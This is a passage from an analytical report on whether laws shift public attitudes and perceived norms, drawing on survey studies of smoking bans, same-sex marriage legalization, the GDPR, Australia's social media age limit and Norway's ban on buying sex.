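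Public support for a law can grow even without good compliance, though. *Lessons from an Evaluation of a Provincial-Level Smoking Control Policy in Shanghai* describes a law that many workplaces struggled to enforce. Support among employees for a total ban in all workplaces still grew from 75.8% to 87.3%. It grew most in hotels, which had had almost no rules on smoking. It did not change reliably among hospital staff, who already had rules and mostly supported them. The researchers suggested that hotel employees had experienced the greatest change. Support among hospital staff also had less room to grow.

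How quickly people experience a law's results may matter most. Smoke disappears from a pub on the first evening of a ban, and customers can judge whether the pub is better or worse. Drivers find out within days whether a seat belt is a nuisance. In both cases, opinions changed most clearly about things people could learn from experience. People can't see secondhand smoke causing lung disease, so they have to rely on what officials and doctors tell them about the danger.

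Smoke-free pubs can't change the minds of smokers who avoid them. In Ireland, 35% of smokers said they avoided pubs because of the law, although nearly all still went at least once in six months. *Public responses to a comprehensive smoking ban* found that smokers who seemed to be the heaviest customers of bars and clubs were the most likely to cut their visits and to oppose the ban. It recommended licensing a few bars to allow smoking, so that strong opponents would not undermine the public consensus. But other research that Fong and colleagues cite found that European smokers support complete bans more than partial ones, and *Correlates of the support for smoke-free policies among smokers* reports that support grew in France and Ireland but varied in the UK, Germany and the Netherlands. Licensed smoking bars might calm the fiercest opponents, but they would also let those opponents avoid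 the smoke-free pubs that seem to have changed other smokers' minds.

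## Did legalizing same-sex marriage change what people believe about it?

Unlike seat belt laws and smoking bans, legalizing same-sex marriage required nothing new of most people. If opinions changed anyway, the likely causes are the law's message and seeing married same-sex couples, rather than a new habit.

The United States is a useful case because same-sex marriage became legal there in stages. Massachusetts legalized it in 2004, and 34 other states and Washington, D.C., followed over the next 11 years. In June 2015 the Supreme Court's ruling in *Obergefell v. Hodges* legalized it in the remaining 15 states.

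### Fifty years of opinion

In the General Social Survey, a long-running national poll, 70% of Americans said in 1973 that homosexuality was "always wrong". *Minority stress, distress, and suicide attempts in three cohorts* reports that the figure had fallen to 43% by 2010. Only a few states had legalized same-sex marriage by then.

Since 1996 Gallup (2026) has asked Americans whether the law should recognize same-sex marriages as valid. Since 2001 it has also asked whether gay or lesbian relations are morally acceptable, regardless of whether the person thinks they should be legal. The table shows the percentage who said yes to each question.

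| | Mar 1996 | May 2004 | May 2009 | May 2015 | July 2015 | May 2018 | May 2022 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sex marriages should be valid | 27 | 42 | 40 | 60 | 58 | 67 | 71 | 65 |
| Gay or lesbian relations are morally acceptable | not asked | 42 | 49 | 63 | not asked | 67 | 71 | 62 |

The May 2004 poll was taken about two weeks before the first weddings in Massachusetts, so 15 points of the 44-point rise in support between 1996 and 2022 came before same-sex couples could marry in any state. Support then stalled for five years and rose by 20 points in the next six, while most states legalized same-sex marriage. Public opinion clearly helped produce these laws.

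The Supreme Court ruling did not visibly change the trend in support for same-sex marriage. Support was 60% seven weeks before the ruling and 58% two weeks after, a difference within the margin of error. It grew by 10 points in the three years before the ruling and by 7 in the three years after. If the ruling had gradually persuaded people, support should have grown faster afterward, though there were fewer opponents to persuade.

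Small differences between polls deserve caution. In four polls from February to July 2004, Gallup asked about same-sex marriage without first asking about gay rights, and support was 32% to 36%. Support was 42% in the May poll, which asked about gay rights first. Question order probably explains most of that gap, which is larger than some of the effects that researchers attribute to laws.

### What Americans thought other Americans believed

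Tankard and Paluck (2017), in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, ran an experiment before the Court's decision was known. They recruited 1,673 participants (Princeton University, *Supreme Court Rulings Can Signal a Shift in Societal Norms*, 2017) through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. One group read an invented expert forecast that a ruling in favor of same-sex marriage was very likely, and another read that it was very unlikely. Those who were led to expect a favorable ruling thought that more Americans supported same-sex marriage, and were more supportive themselves, than the other group.

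Tankard and Paluck then surveyed a different group of 1,063 people five times between March and late July 2015, ending four weeks after the real ruling. Perceived support for same-sex marriage jumped right after the ruling among both liberals and conservatives, but personal attitudes did not reliably change. Separate data from different people before and after the ruling showed the same pattern.

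The experiment may have moved attitudes because it compared two opposite forecasts, and some of the gap between the groups could come from people who became less supportive after reading that the Court would probably rule against same-sex marriage. In real life, anyone who already expected the ruling learned less from it. The participants had also just read an unusual piece of news, and their answers may have reflected that more than a lasting change of mind. The survey is therefore better evidence of what the ruling did. Tankard suggested that opinions are harder to change than perceived norms because they are tied to a person's other views, such as religious ones (Association for Psychological Science, *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms*).

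The jump fits McAdams's view of a law as evidence of public opinion, but the ruling was not the only evidence people saw that week. Crowds celebrated, newly married couples posted photographs and the White House was lit in rainbow colors. Paluck's lab now suspects that such reactions matter more than the decision itself. One reason, given in Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?*, is that perceived norms moved against the Court when its 2022 abortion ruling leaked. Evidence from Taiwan also suggests that people judge public opinion by watching each other. *Perception of Attitudes of the General Population toward Homosexuality in Taiwan* surveyed 4,562 people through Facebook and found that they judged the public less accepting at the end of the debate on legalizing same-sex marriage than at its beginning.

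*The Impact of Laws on Norms Perceptions* (Eisner, Turner-Zwinkels and Spini, 2021) examines a Swiss law that attracted less attention. In its first study, 830 residents of the canton of Vaud overestimated how much others disapproved of same-sex marriage and parenting, a pattern called pluralistic ignorance. Switzerland then allowed people to adopt a same-sex partner's child. In a second study of 437 people, those told about this law thought society disapproved less of same-sex parents than those not told. News of a law can therefore shift perceived norms without crowds or photographs. However, the gap between perceived and actual disapproval did not reliably shrink.

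### States that legalized before the Court ruled

The Supreme Court ruling applied to everyone on the same day, which left no comparison group. In earlier years, some states had legalized same-sex marriage and others hadn't, so those states can be compared.

Flores and Barclay (2016), in *Backlash, Consensus, Legitimacy, or Polarization*, set out four possibilities. A law might provoke a backlash, make the group it favors seem more legitimate, push supporters and opponents further apart, or follow an existing consensus and change nothing. They used a national election survey that had interviewed the same people before and after several states legalized same-sex marriage between November 2012 and July 2013. In those states, 47% of initial opponents changed their minds, compared with 24% in states where same-sex marriage remained illegal, according to a press release that the website GayCalgary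 reposted.

The 24% reflects change in opinion that was happening anyway. Subtracting it leaves at most 23 points for the law, and some of those may have other causes. In November 2012, for example, voters in Maine, Maryland and Washington approved same-sex marriage by referendum, after campaigns to persuade them. Iowa legalized it without a referendum, through a 2009 ruling by the state's Supreme Court. Kreitzer, Hamilton and Tolbert telephoned the same Iowans before and after the ruling and found that some became more supportive. They concluded that the new norm pressured these people to change their attitudes, but the pressure may have changed only what they told the interviewer.

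The largest American study, *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced implicit and explicit antigay bias* (Ofosu et al., 2019), covers a longer period. It analyzed about a million responses collected over 12 years by Project Implicit, a website where visitors can test their own biases. Explicit bias is what people report about their feelings toward gay people. Implicit bias is measured by how quickly they associate gay and straight people with good and bad words. Both kinds were stable or already declining before a state legalized same-sex marriage, and afterward they fell about twice as fast.

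Anti-gay bias rose immediately after the federal ruling in the 15 states that had not already legalized same-sex marriage. Eric Hehman, the senior researcher, suggested in McGill University's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S* that support in these states was not yet high enough for most people to accept the ruling. He also said that laws and attitudes may influence each other. According to the online magazine Inverse, he suspects that the rise later evened out.

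Laws that banned employers from discriminating against gay workers may have increased support for same-sex marriage. *Effect of State and Local Sexual Orientation Anti-Discrimination Laws on Labor Market* (2024) used Pew Research Center polls to compare states with and without these bans. Support had been growing at the same pace in both groups, but after the bans it grew more in the states that had them, and it stayed higher. This is one of the clearer cases of a change spreading beyond what a law covers, as Bilz and Nadler's test requires, though a local campaign could have produced both the ban and the change in opinion.

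### The backlash that researchers could not find

Before the 2015 ruling, some commentators warned the Court that moving too fast would turn people against gay rights. *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes* (Bishin, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) tested that warning by randomly assigning people to read one of four news stories. The stories were about a court legalizing gay rights in Oregon, the state legislature doing so, a gay pride parade or, for comparison, gun control. Participants then reported how warmly they felt toward gay men and lesbians, whether they supported same-sex marriage and how much the issue mattered to them.

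They also studied responses to two real Supreme Court decisions favorable to same-sex couples in June 2013. They surveyed more than 2,400 people earlier that month, according to the University of California, Irvine, and asked a new sample the same questions in the days after the decisions. They found no backlash with either approach, even among groups that already disliked gay people or had psychological traits that might make them lash out.

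This seems to contradict the rise in bias that Ofosu and colleagues found, but part of the conflict is about definitions. Bishin and colleagues count only a large, negative and lasting shift as backlash, so the rise would not count if Hehman is right that bias in the 15 states later evened out. Bishin and colleagues also surveyed people within days of the 2013 decisions, which brought same-sex marriage to only one state whose voters had banned it, California. They could not have detected a reaction to the much broader 2015 ruling.

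### European laws

European countries also recognized same-sex couples at different times, some through marriage and others through registered partnerships, which carry many of the same rights. *Do Laws Shape Attitudes?* (Aksoy, Carpenter and colleagues, 2020) used surveys of more than 325,000 people in 32 countries between 2002 and 2016 that asked whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish.

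Agreement was 40 percentage points higher in countries and years with legal recognition, but most of that gap existed for other reasons. It shrank to 9.8 points when the researchers accounted for people's age, education and religion, for national income and for other gay rights laws. They then compared each country with itself over time and attributed to the law only departures from that country's steady trend. This reduced the estimate to 3.5 points, about a third of the 10-point increase in agreement across Europe over the period.

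The estimated effect is no longer reliable without the trend lines. Tests for parallel trends before the laws also gave mixed results. Agreement was unusually low two years before a typical law, so part of the later rise may have been a return to normal. The improvement appeared within two years and then faded, though Aksoy and colleagues caution that their yearly estimates are imprecise. French smokers' support for smoke-free bars, by contrast, kept growing for years.

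Aksoy and colleagues also found that the laws barely changed attitudes on other matters, such as whether immigrants cause crime or enrich cultural life. This makes it less likely that a general turn toward tolerance explains the 3.5 points, but it also suggests that the laws changed attitudes toward one group without changing people's broader values.

The kind of law may matter. Abou-Chadi and Finnigan (2019), in *Rights for Same-Sex Couples and Public Attitudes Toward Gays and Lesbians*, used the same European survey and found that marriage laws improved attitudes while registered partnerships and marriage bans worsened them, especially among nonreligious and less educated people. They argue that marriage includes same-sex couples in an institution everyone shares, while a separate status marks them as a special group receiving new benefits. The negative effect of partnerships is uncertain,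 however. Carpenter (2017), in *Relationship Recognition for Same-Sex Couples and Attitudes Toward LGBT People*, used Gallup's surveys of European countries from 2007 to 2016 and found that attitudes improved after both kinds of law, though the result was more robust for marriage. Aksoy and colleagues had too few changes in the law to estimate the effects of marriage and partnership separately.

### Why the results differ

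The table sets the main studies next to each other.

| Study | Who answered | Time covered | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tankard and Paluck, experiment | 1,673 online workers | Reactions to a forecast | Perceived norms and personal attitudes both became more favorable |
| Tankard and Paluck, survey | The same 1,063 people five times | March to July 2015 | Perceived norms became more favorable, attitudes did not |
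| Flores and Barclay | The same people before and after | Around the laws of 2012–13 | More opponents changed their minds in states that legalized |
| Bishin and colleagues | Different people before and after | Days around the 2013 rulings | No backlash |
| Ofosu and colleagues | Visitors to a website | 12 years | Bias fell faster after state laws, rose in 15 states after the federal ruling |
| Aksoy and colleagues | Over 325,000 Europeans | 2002–2016 | Tolerance rose by 3.5 points, then the effect faded |
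| Abou-Chadi and Finnigan | Respondents to the same European survey | Eight survey rounds | Attitudes improved after marriage laws, worsened after partnerships |

The studies disagree partly because they covered different lengths of time. Four weeks may be too short for people to rethink a view tied to their religion, and the studies that found changed attitudes covered months or years. But time can't be the whole explanation, since the European effect faded and Gallup's trend didn't speed up after 2015.

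A more important difference is that most Americans already lived in a state with same-sex marriage when the Supreme Court ruled. The ruling did not change the law where they lived, and any effect of their own state's law on their attitudes would have begun earlier. Tankard and Paluck therefore measured what a national ruling added, while Flores and Barclay measured what happened when same-sex marriage became legal where people lived, so both results can be right. Ofosu and colleagues' result can also be right, because a sample of 1,063 probably included only a few hundred people from the 15 states, too few to reveal a modest rise in bias.

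It is harder to tell whether people resent a law because outsiders imposed it. The 15 states were also among the more conservative, so their residents might have reacted badly to any such law. The European evidence counts against that alternative, because in countries with less gender equality, laws from people's own national governments improved attitudes most among religious, rural and less educated people. But "local" only loosely describes the 35 American states that moved first, since many of them legalized under a state or federal court order rather than by the choice of voters or legislators. *Pink Work* (2018), a study of employment among same-sex couples, found that legalization had the same effect whether it came from a court or a statute. Bishin and colleagues found no backlash against either the fictional court or the fictional legislature. The imposed-law explanation is plausible,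 but it rests mainly on one short-lived rise in 15 states that differed from the rest in other ways.

The results also depend on what researchers measured. Some opponents may have hidden their views after legalization, but the timed task is harder to fake, so the drop in implicit bias is evidence that hiding doesn't fully explain the change. Tolerance is also easier to grant than moral approval, since a person can agree that gay people should live as they wish and still think their relationships are wrong. *Effects of Same-Sex Legislation on Attitudes toward Homosexuality* used World Values Survey data from 1989 to 2014, including data from countries outside Europe. The survey asks whether homosexuality is justifiable, and the paper found that laws improved attitudes only among people who were already generally supportive.

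Project Implicit's visitors also choose to take part, and different people visit each year. If legalization made sympathetic people more curious about the test, average bias would fall without anyone changing their mind. To address this, Ofosu and colleagues also used more than 10,000 answers from the American National Election Studies of 2008, 2012 and 2016, as PinkNews' *Homophobia fell faster after same-sex marriage laws, research finds* (2019) describes. Their different tests all gave results in the same direction. The best reading of the evidence is that a state's or country's own marriage law modestly sped up a change in attitudes that had already begun, while the federal ruling quickly changed what people thought others believed.

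### Falling support under the same law

National support for same-sex marriage stopped growing after 2022. By 2025 it had held at 68% to 71% for several years, but the gap between the parties had widened, according to Gallup's *Record Party Divide 10 Years After Same-Sex Marriage Ruling*. In May 2026 support was 65% nationally, 87% among Democrats, 67% among independents and 37% among Republicans. Republican support was 55% in 2021 and 2022 and is now back at its 2015 level, according to Axios' *Republican support for marriage equality, LGBTQ+ rights sinks* (2026). FOX 13's *Support for same-sex marriage hits new low, poll shows* reports that since 2022 support has not changed among Democrats and has dropped six points among independents.

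The Supreme Court's 2015 ruling still stands, and in 2025 the Court turned down a request to overturn it. Republican support rose by 18 points and then fell by 18 points while the law stayed the same, so the law's existence can't explain both changes and may explain neither. A delayed backlash is unlikely to have caused the fall, because it would have had to begin about seven years after the ruling, when Republican support was at its highest.

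Some of the 18-point drop among Republicans could be due to sorting, if supporters of same-sex marriage left the party or opponents joined it. But sorting alone would not change national support, which fell by six points. If about three in ten adults are Republicans, an 18-point drop among them would lower national support by about five points on its own.

Acceptance has also fallen on questions other than marriage. The share of Americans who call gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable fell from 71% in 2022 to 62% in 2026, and the share who call changing one's gender morally acceptable fell from 46% in 2021 to 38% in 2026. Only 5% of Republicans now find changing one's gender acceptable. Disputes over transgender rights may have affected Republicans' views of gay people too, or party leaders and media may have influenced views on both, and Gallup's polls can't separate these explanations.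 Either way, a decade of legal marriage did not prevent opinion from shifting.

Republican support might have fallen even further without legalization, and overall support remains five points higher than it was just before the ruling. But every state has had the same law since June 2015, so researchers have no states without same-sex marriage for comparison.

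## Do laws that bind technology companies change what users think?

Seat belt laws and smoking bans apply to ordinary people, but technology laws, including most of the new AI laws, mainly regulate companies and require nothing of users. Users learn about these laws from side effects, such as a new pop-up or a friend's closed account. Researchers have surveyed users before and after two such laws: the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applied from May 2018, and Australia's minimum age of 16 for social media accounts, which took effect on December 10, 2025.

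### What Europeans learned from the GDPR

The GDPR requires organizations to have a legal ground, such as consent, for using personal data. It also gives people rights, including the right to see the data a company holds about them, to have it deleted, and to contest certain decisions that a computer makes alone.

Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, questioned roughly 28,000 people on data protection in 2015 and a similar number in March 2019, ten months after the GDPR began to apply. The table shows some of the answers. Only internet users answered the questions on control and privacy statements, and only those who felt they lacked complete control answered the question on concern.

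| Percentage who | 2015 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Had heard of a national authority that protects their data | 37 | 57 |
| Felt in complete control of the information they give online | 15 | 14 |
| Felt in partial control | 50 | 51 |
| Felt they had no control | 31 | 30 |
| Were concerned about lacking complete control | 67 | 62 |
| Read privacy statements, fully or in part | 67 | 60 |

People learned about the law. By 2019, 67% had heard of the GDPR and 73% had heard of at least one of the rights it guarantees. In 2024, six years after the law began to apply, a Eurobarometer on justice and rights found that awareness of the GDPR had risen to 72%, and that 68% had heard of a national authority. But only 40% said they knew what the GDPR was, up from 36% in 2019.

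Knowing about the rights barely changed how much control people felt they had. The small drop in concern could mean that the law reassured some of them, but then they should also have felt more in control. The surveys also can't separate the law's effect from that of other events. Two months before the GDPR applied, newspapers revealed that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had collected data on millions of Facebook users, which probably made Europeans more worried. And because the GDPR applied throughout the EU on the same day, no member state can serve as a comparison.

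Bauer, Gerdon and colleagues (2021), in *Did the GDPR Increase Trust in Data Collectors?*, reasoned that a privacy law should raise trust because it lets the state punish those who misuse data. They questioned a panel of Germans around the date the law began to apply, and in a separate experiment gave some participants a few sentences about the GDPR. Participants in the experiment didn't become more trusting, though they may have learned little because the law had already been in the news. But trust didn't grow in the panel either, whose members had lived through the law's introduction.

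### Consent banners and resignation

The part of European privacy law that most people see is the banner asking them to accept cookies, the small files that websites use to recognize and track visitors. An older EU rule already required consent for most cookies, and the GDPR raised the standard for consent. *Data Protection or Data Frustration?* (Strycharz, Ausloos and Helberger, 2020), a survey of people in the Netherlands, found frustration with the GDPR among a public that was well aware of it.

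People notice the benefit of a smoke-free pub at once, but the GDPR benefits them by preventing things, such as a company selling their browsing history, so the benefit is harder to see. They do notice the chore of dismissing consent banners.

Clicking "accept" on a consent banner is weak evidence of how much a person values privacy, because the banner's design affects the choice. Nouwens and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, found that only 11.8% of the banners they checked on popular British websites met minimal legal requirements. Their small experiment found that removing the option to refuse from the banner's first page raised consent by more than 20 percentage points. Utz and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, tested banners on a German website and estimated that fewer than 0.1% of visitors would agree to tracking by outside companies if the site didn't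 steer them and asked separately for each purpose.

Many people who click "accept" may care about privacy but see no point in refusing. *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (Turow, Hennessy and Draper, 2015) called this resignation. In its survey of about 1,500 Americans, 58% agreed both that they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them and that they had come to accept having little. Americans held these views without the GDPR, so the law can't have caused them. But resignation would also explain the European pattern, in which people knew their rights better, felt no more in control and read fewer privacy statements.

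Some Europeans used the GDPR to opt out of tracking. Aridor, Che and Salz's *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry* found that a company tracking visitors to travel websites could observe about 12.5% fewer of them after the law took effect. The people who opted out probably valued privacy already and now had an easier way to protect it.

Researchers could find out whether the GDPR made people value privacy more by using Bilz and Nadler's test, looking at conduct that the law doesn't regulate. The GDPR exempts purely personal activities, so it doesn't stop anyone from reading a partner's messages. If Europeans object more strongly to that than they did before 2018, while people outside the EU do not, the law might have changed a value. The Eurobarometer questions measure awareness, concern and habits, none of which is a good substitute.

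### Australia's age limit

Australia's law requires certain social media platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent people under 16 from holding accounts. The online safety regulator, eSafety, listed ten platforms it considered covered, including YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat, Instagram and Facebook. Companies can face penalties of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars (about $35 million), but children and parents face none. Children can still watch whatever a platform shows to visitors without an account.

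In the week Australia's social media ban for children began, 79% of 1,598 adults supported it, according to Monash University's *4 in 5 Australian adults support social media ban for kids*. The law therefore mostly followed adult opinion, and researchers have to look for its influence in smaller changes afterward.

The most detailed evidence comes from the regulator, eSafety, which is following families for two years. Its report *Early days, early insights* (July 2026) covers 803 children aged 10 to 15, each with one parent, who answered a survey in November and December 2025 and again in March and April 2026. The first survey included 4,121 such pairs. The table shows the main results as percentages, with a star marking statistically reliable changes.

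| | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform* | 52.4 | 42.1 |
| Children who had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks* | 85.9 | 81.5 |
| Children who thought "most kids my age use social media"* | 85.1 | 74.0 |
| Children who thought those without social media were missing out* | 43.3 | 36.3 |
| Parents who thought accounts were common among their child's peers* | 73.4 | 60.0 |
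| Parents who felt pressure to conform to what other parents allow* | 22.6 | 17.3 |
| Parents who worried that their child would be left out | 27.7 | 28.4 |
| Parents who supported the age limit | 68.6 | 68.1 |
| Parents unaware that their child had used social media* | 23.3 | 33.3 |

The platforms did much less than the law intended. Of the children, 37% had an account before and after the law took effect, 13% went from having one to having none, and 5% gained one. Most of those who lost their last account kept using the platforms without one. Among children who still had an account, half said the platform had never asked them to confirm their age, and 37% said their account listed them as 16 or older. About 11% said a parent had helped them get around the age limit.

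Children may have become less willing to admit to having an account, but this probably doesn't explain much of the drop. Over a third of those with an account at the start, or nearly a fifth of all the children surveyed, said a platform had closed one because of the law. That is more than enough to explain the 13% who no longer had any.

### Beliefs about other children changed most

The share of children who believed that most children use social media fell by 11 percentage points, while actual use of the restricted platforms fell by only about 4. Whether their beliefs became less accurate depends on what they understood by "use". Four out of five children still used at least one restricted platform, largely because most of them watch YouTube. But the share with their own account fell from just over half to well under half. Children who took "use" to mean having an account therefore had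 good reason to change their answer, while for those who counted watching videos, the law may have created a misperception instead of correcting one.

Parents' support for the law did not change, nor did their answers to other questions about it, such as whether it made them feel supported. Americans responded similarly to the US Supreme Court's ruling on same-sex marriage, except that they changed their estimate of what others approved of, while Australian families changed their estimate of what others did.

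Children's attitudes are harder to judge because eSafety didn't ask them whether they supported the limit. In the second survey, it asked children and parents what age was right for a first account. Children's answers averaged 13.6, close to the minimum of 13 that most platforms had set before the law, while parents' averaged about 15. Without 2025 answers to the same question, we can't tell whether either average had changed.

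If people mostly change their minds by experiencing a law's results, Australian parents had little reason to change theirs. Irish smokers came to support their ban once the smoke had gone, but in Australia the problem the law targeted remained. Before the law, 44% of the children expected it to affect them badly and 19% expected it to affect them well. Three months in, 65% said it had made no difference to them, and measures of their sleep, self-esteem, distress and wellbeing had not changed.

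eSafety plans to compare children who lost their accounts with children who kept them, which would be a better test of this idea. The comparison will need care, since children who gave platforms their true age may have been more likely to lose their accounts, and may also differ in what they think about rules.

### Less pressure on parents, and less knowledge

The fall in the share of parents who felt pressure to conform is the result that most resembles a useful change in a norm. Saying no to TikTok is easier for a parent when other parents say no too. McAdams would call the law a focal point for these families. Lessig's account of dueling also fits, since a parent who already disliked social media can now cite the law. One parent told the regulator that the law "has made saying no so much easier".

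Most of the change came from parents of children aged 10 to 12. The pressure they felt fell from 2.5 to 2.1 on a five-point scale, while for parents of children aged 13 to 15 it fell from 2.5 to 2.4, which could be chance. Most platforms' own rules already barred children under 13, so the law changed little about what these children were supposed to do, but it put the government's authority behind a rule that many families had ignored. This suggests that the law helped parents as an excuse or a signal, regardless of how many accounts the platforms closed.

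The same parents also became the least aware of their children's social media use. Among children aged 10 to 12 who had used social media in the past four weeks, the share whose parents didn't know rose from 35% to 49%. For the older group, the rise from 14% to 21% was not statistically reliable. Children may have started to hide their use, or parents may have assumed that the law had worked. Parents may also have been unusually alert during the first survey, when the coming law was in the news every week. If many parents assumed the law had worked, that would also explain why they thought accounts were less common among their child's friends and why they felt less pressure. Part of the change in norms would then depend on a mistaken belief that parents could correct at any time.

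A norm based on such a mistake could reverse. One parent told the regulator about a 14-year-old who left Snapchat when the law changed and enjoyed the break, but went back because friends were still using it or had returned. Cooter expects norms to unravel this way when too few people follow them. Roy's warning also applies, since children who see their friends' accounts stay open may conclude that the government isn't serious about the next rule either.

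### Smaller studies of the same law

Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, tried to isolate the law's effect on social media use. They surveyed 436 adolescents aged 12 to 16 before the law and 408 of them again three months later. They used regression discontinuity, which compares people just below a cutoff with people just above it, as Lane and colleagues did with legal limits. A teenager a month short of 16 should be nearly identical to one who turned 16 a month ago, except that the law covers only the younger one.

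The researchers found no reliable difference at age 16, but they compared 49 teenagers below the cutoff with 38 above it, too few to rule one out. The estimated gap in daily use was about 5 percentage points, with an uncertainty range from 92 points in one direction to 83 in the other. They had planned a sample large enough to detect a gap of 45 points, which would have required the law to halve daily use.

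Their simpler figures suggest a modest effect. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among those aged 14 and 15, and rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 and over. The two groups began almost level, and a difference-in-differences comparison gives a reduction of 18 points. But only 97 older teenagers answered the second survey, and the younger ones may have become less willing to admit to daily use. The results also can't safely be generalized to Australia as a whole, because the researchers recruited mostly through parents who volunteered, and two-thirds of the teenagers lived in New South Wales.

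A third survey found little effect on use. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) describes research by James Cook University and Deakin University, published in *JAMA Pediatrics* in December. Of 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15 who answered in July 2026, 57 had lost an account, but 105 had kept or created at least one. Their daily use was similar to that of a group surveyed in February 2024. The two groups were different people, and the first was surveyed almost two years before the law began, so use could have risen and then fallen back between the surveys.

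The Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI), an American nonprofit whose members include technology companies, asked more about opinions. *A Ban Briefing* (Powers-O'Brien, 2025) reports that 65% of Australian parents and 38% of children aged 10 to 17 supported the age limit in its first survey, in October 2025. After the law took effect, the figures were 66% and 43%, according to Biometric Update's *FOSI reports suggest support growing for Australia's social media age minimum*. With about 1,000 children in each survey, the 5-point rise among children is slightly more than chance would usually produce. The share of children who feared losing important connections fell from 56% to 39%, possibly because most of them hadn't lost any.

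The Family Online Safety Institute's most striking result concerns mental health, and it is weaker than it looks. *Australia Social Media Ban* (2026) reports that 33% of children and 42% of parents had been confident the ban would help, and that 58% and 62% later agreed it was helping. But the first question asked how confident people were in a prediction, while the second asked whether they agreed with a statement. Although some press coverage describes the second survey as six months into the ban, the institute carried it out in March and April 2026, at the same time as the regulator's follow-up, which found no change in children's wellbeing. The institute's results therefore show what people believed about the law's benefits, not whether children felt better. TikTok helped pay for the research, but that probably doesn't explain a result that favors a ban on TikTok accounts.

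The regulator planned its own six-month survey for June and July 2026 and has not yet published the results. A commercial research firm, Pureprofile (2026), surveyed 1,025 parents, teachers and young people about six months after the law began. It found that support had risen from 73% to 76%, and that the share of under-16s who could still reach the restricted platforms had fallen from 84% to 78%. These changes are small and in line with the three-month results.

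### Did children turn to AI chatbots instead?

The evidence so far doesn't show that the social media age limit pushed children toward AI companion apps, which are not on the regulator's list and would need a separate rule to have an age limit. eSafety asked the same children how often they used AI chatbots, assistants or companions before the law and three months after, and found no reliable change. Critics had feared that children shut out of social media would spend more time elsewhere online, and the children did use messaging apps more. The share using them at least daily rose from 41% to 52%. They also played online video games slightly more often.

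Barnes and colleagues asked teenagers whether their time with AI companions had changed since the law began. Depending on the age group, 23% to 40% said they now spent less time, and 8% to 12% said more. This seems to conflict with the regulator's result, but the questions differed. Barnes's team asked only about companions and relied on teenagers' memory of their earlier use, while the regulator grouped companions with homework helpers and other chatbots and compared two separate answers. Answers about the past are less reliable, and teenagers who knew the study was about reducing screen time may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

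Neither result is good evidence of what would happen under a law that worked, because most children kept their access to social media and had little to replace. The increase in messaging shows that some children move their social life elsewhere when platforms become harder to use, and a child who loses every account might still turn to a chatbot for company.

### The limits of before-and-after surveys

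Every Australian survey compares the country at two points in time, and other things besides the law changed between them. The regulator ran its first survey at the end of the school year and the start of the summer holidays, and its second during term time. It suspects this is why children reported more homework in the second survey. The children were also about four months older by then, which should have raised the number of accounts, so the law may have reduced accounts by slightly more than the 10 points in the table.

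Opinion elsewhere was moving without such a law. In the United States, Pew Research Center's *Majority of Americans support banning social media for kids under 16* (2026) reports that support for requiring parental consent before a minor opens an account rose from 81% in 2023 to 85% in 2026. An Ipsos poll in 30 countries, described in Star-Telegram's *Should kids use social media?*, found that 71% of people thought children aged 14 and under should not have access to social media, up 6 points from 2024. At that rate, support would rise only about a point in four months. A similarly slow trend in children's beliefs about their friends could not explain a fall of 11 points. A burst of publicity could explain it, and eSafety itself suggests that conversations in schools, homes and the media may have shifted these beliefs more than closed accounts did.

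The first survey may also have come too late to serve as a baseline. Parliament passed the law in late 2024, and the government launched a national advertising campaign in October 2025. When the regulator first surveyed them, 96% of parents and 92% of children had already heard of the age limit. If a law influences people mainly by showing what the public approves of, as McAdams argued, much of its influence could have come when Parliament passed it. The surveys would then have captured only the further change when the law took effect.

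These surveys also didn't ask whether Australians now think worse of platforms that let underage children keep accounts, which is the change in opinion that experiments on legal limits would lead one to expect. iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the government defended the law by comparing it to minimum drinking ages. In the alcohol story that Lane and colleagues used, participants judged the shopkeeper. The shopkeeper's counterpart in Australia is the platform that lets a 15-year-old keep an account. A child with an account breaks no law, so the limit gives people no new reason to think worse of the child, and any new disapproval should fall on the company.

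A comparison country would solve several of these problems. The Family Online Safety Institute already asks Americans the same survey questions, and in October 2025 it found that 58% of American parents and 36% of American children supported an age limit of 16. If it surveys Americans again, researchers can compare the changes in Australia and the United States. Other countries may soon start similar limits at later dates, which would allow more comparisons. The British government announced a similar plan for under-16s in June 2026, and France's National Assembly has passed a limit of 15. But these governments are partly following Australia, and their citizens have read about its law, so the law may already have changed opinion there. As with American smoking bans, the comparison would then understate the law's effect.

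## When do laws leave attitudes unchanged or turn people against them?

Australian parents supported the social media age limit about as much three months after it began as they had before. Three months is a short time, but other laws have also left opinions unchanged, including some that legislators passed to change people's minds.

### Norway's ban on buying sex

Norway made buying sex a crime on January 1, 2009. The buyer commits the offense, not the seller, and one of the law's stated goals was to change attitudes.

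*Do laws affect attitudes* (Kotsadam and Jakobsson, 2011) found that Norway's ban on buying sex had no effect on the general population's moral attitudes toward prostitution. People became more negative toward buying sex only in Oslo. According to Kjønnsforskning.no's *Ban on the purchase of sex has changed attitudes*, the economist Andreas Kotsadam and Niklas Jakobsson sent a questionnaire to 2,500 Norwegians before the ban and asked the same people again a year later, when it was in force. They did the same in Sweden, where the law didn't change that year. Kotsadam also told the magazine that young people had become more negative than other age groups.

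In *Do Laws Affect Attitudes*, an earlier version of the paper, Jakobsson and Kotsadam (2010) attributed the Oslo result to prostitution having been more visible there. But the number of people selling sex in Norway had also grown sharply in 2008, and Oslo residents were the most likely to notice. Some may have become more negative for that reason.

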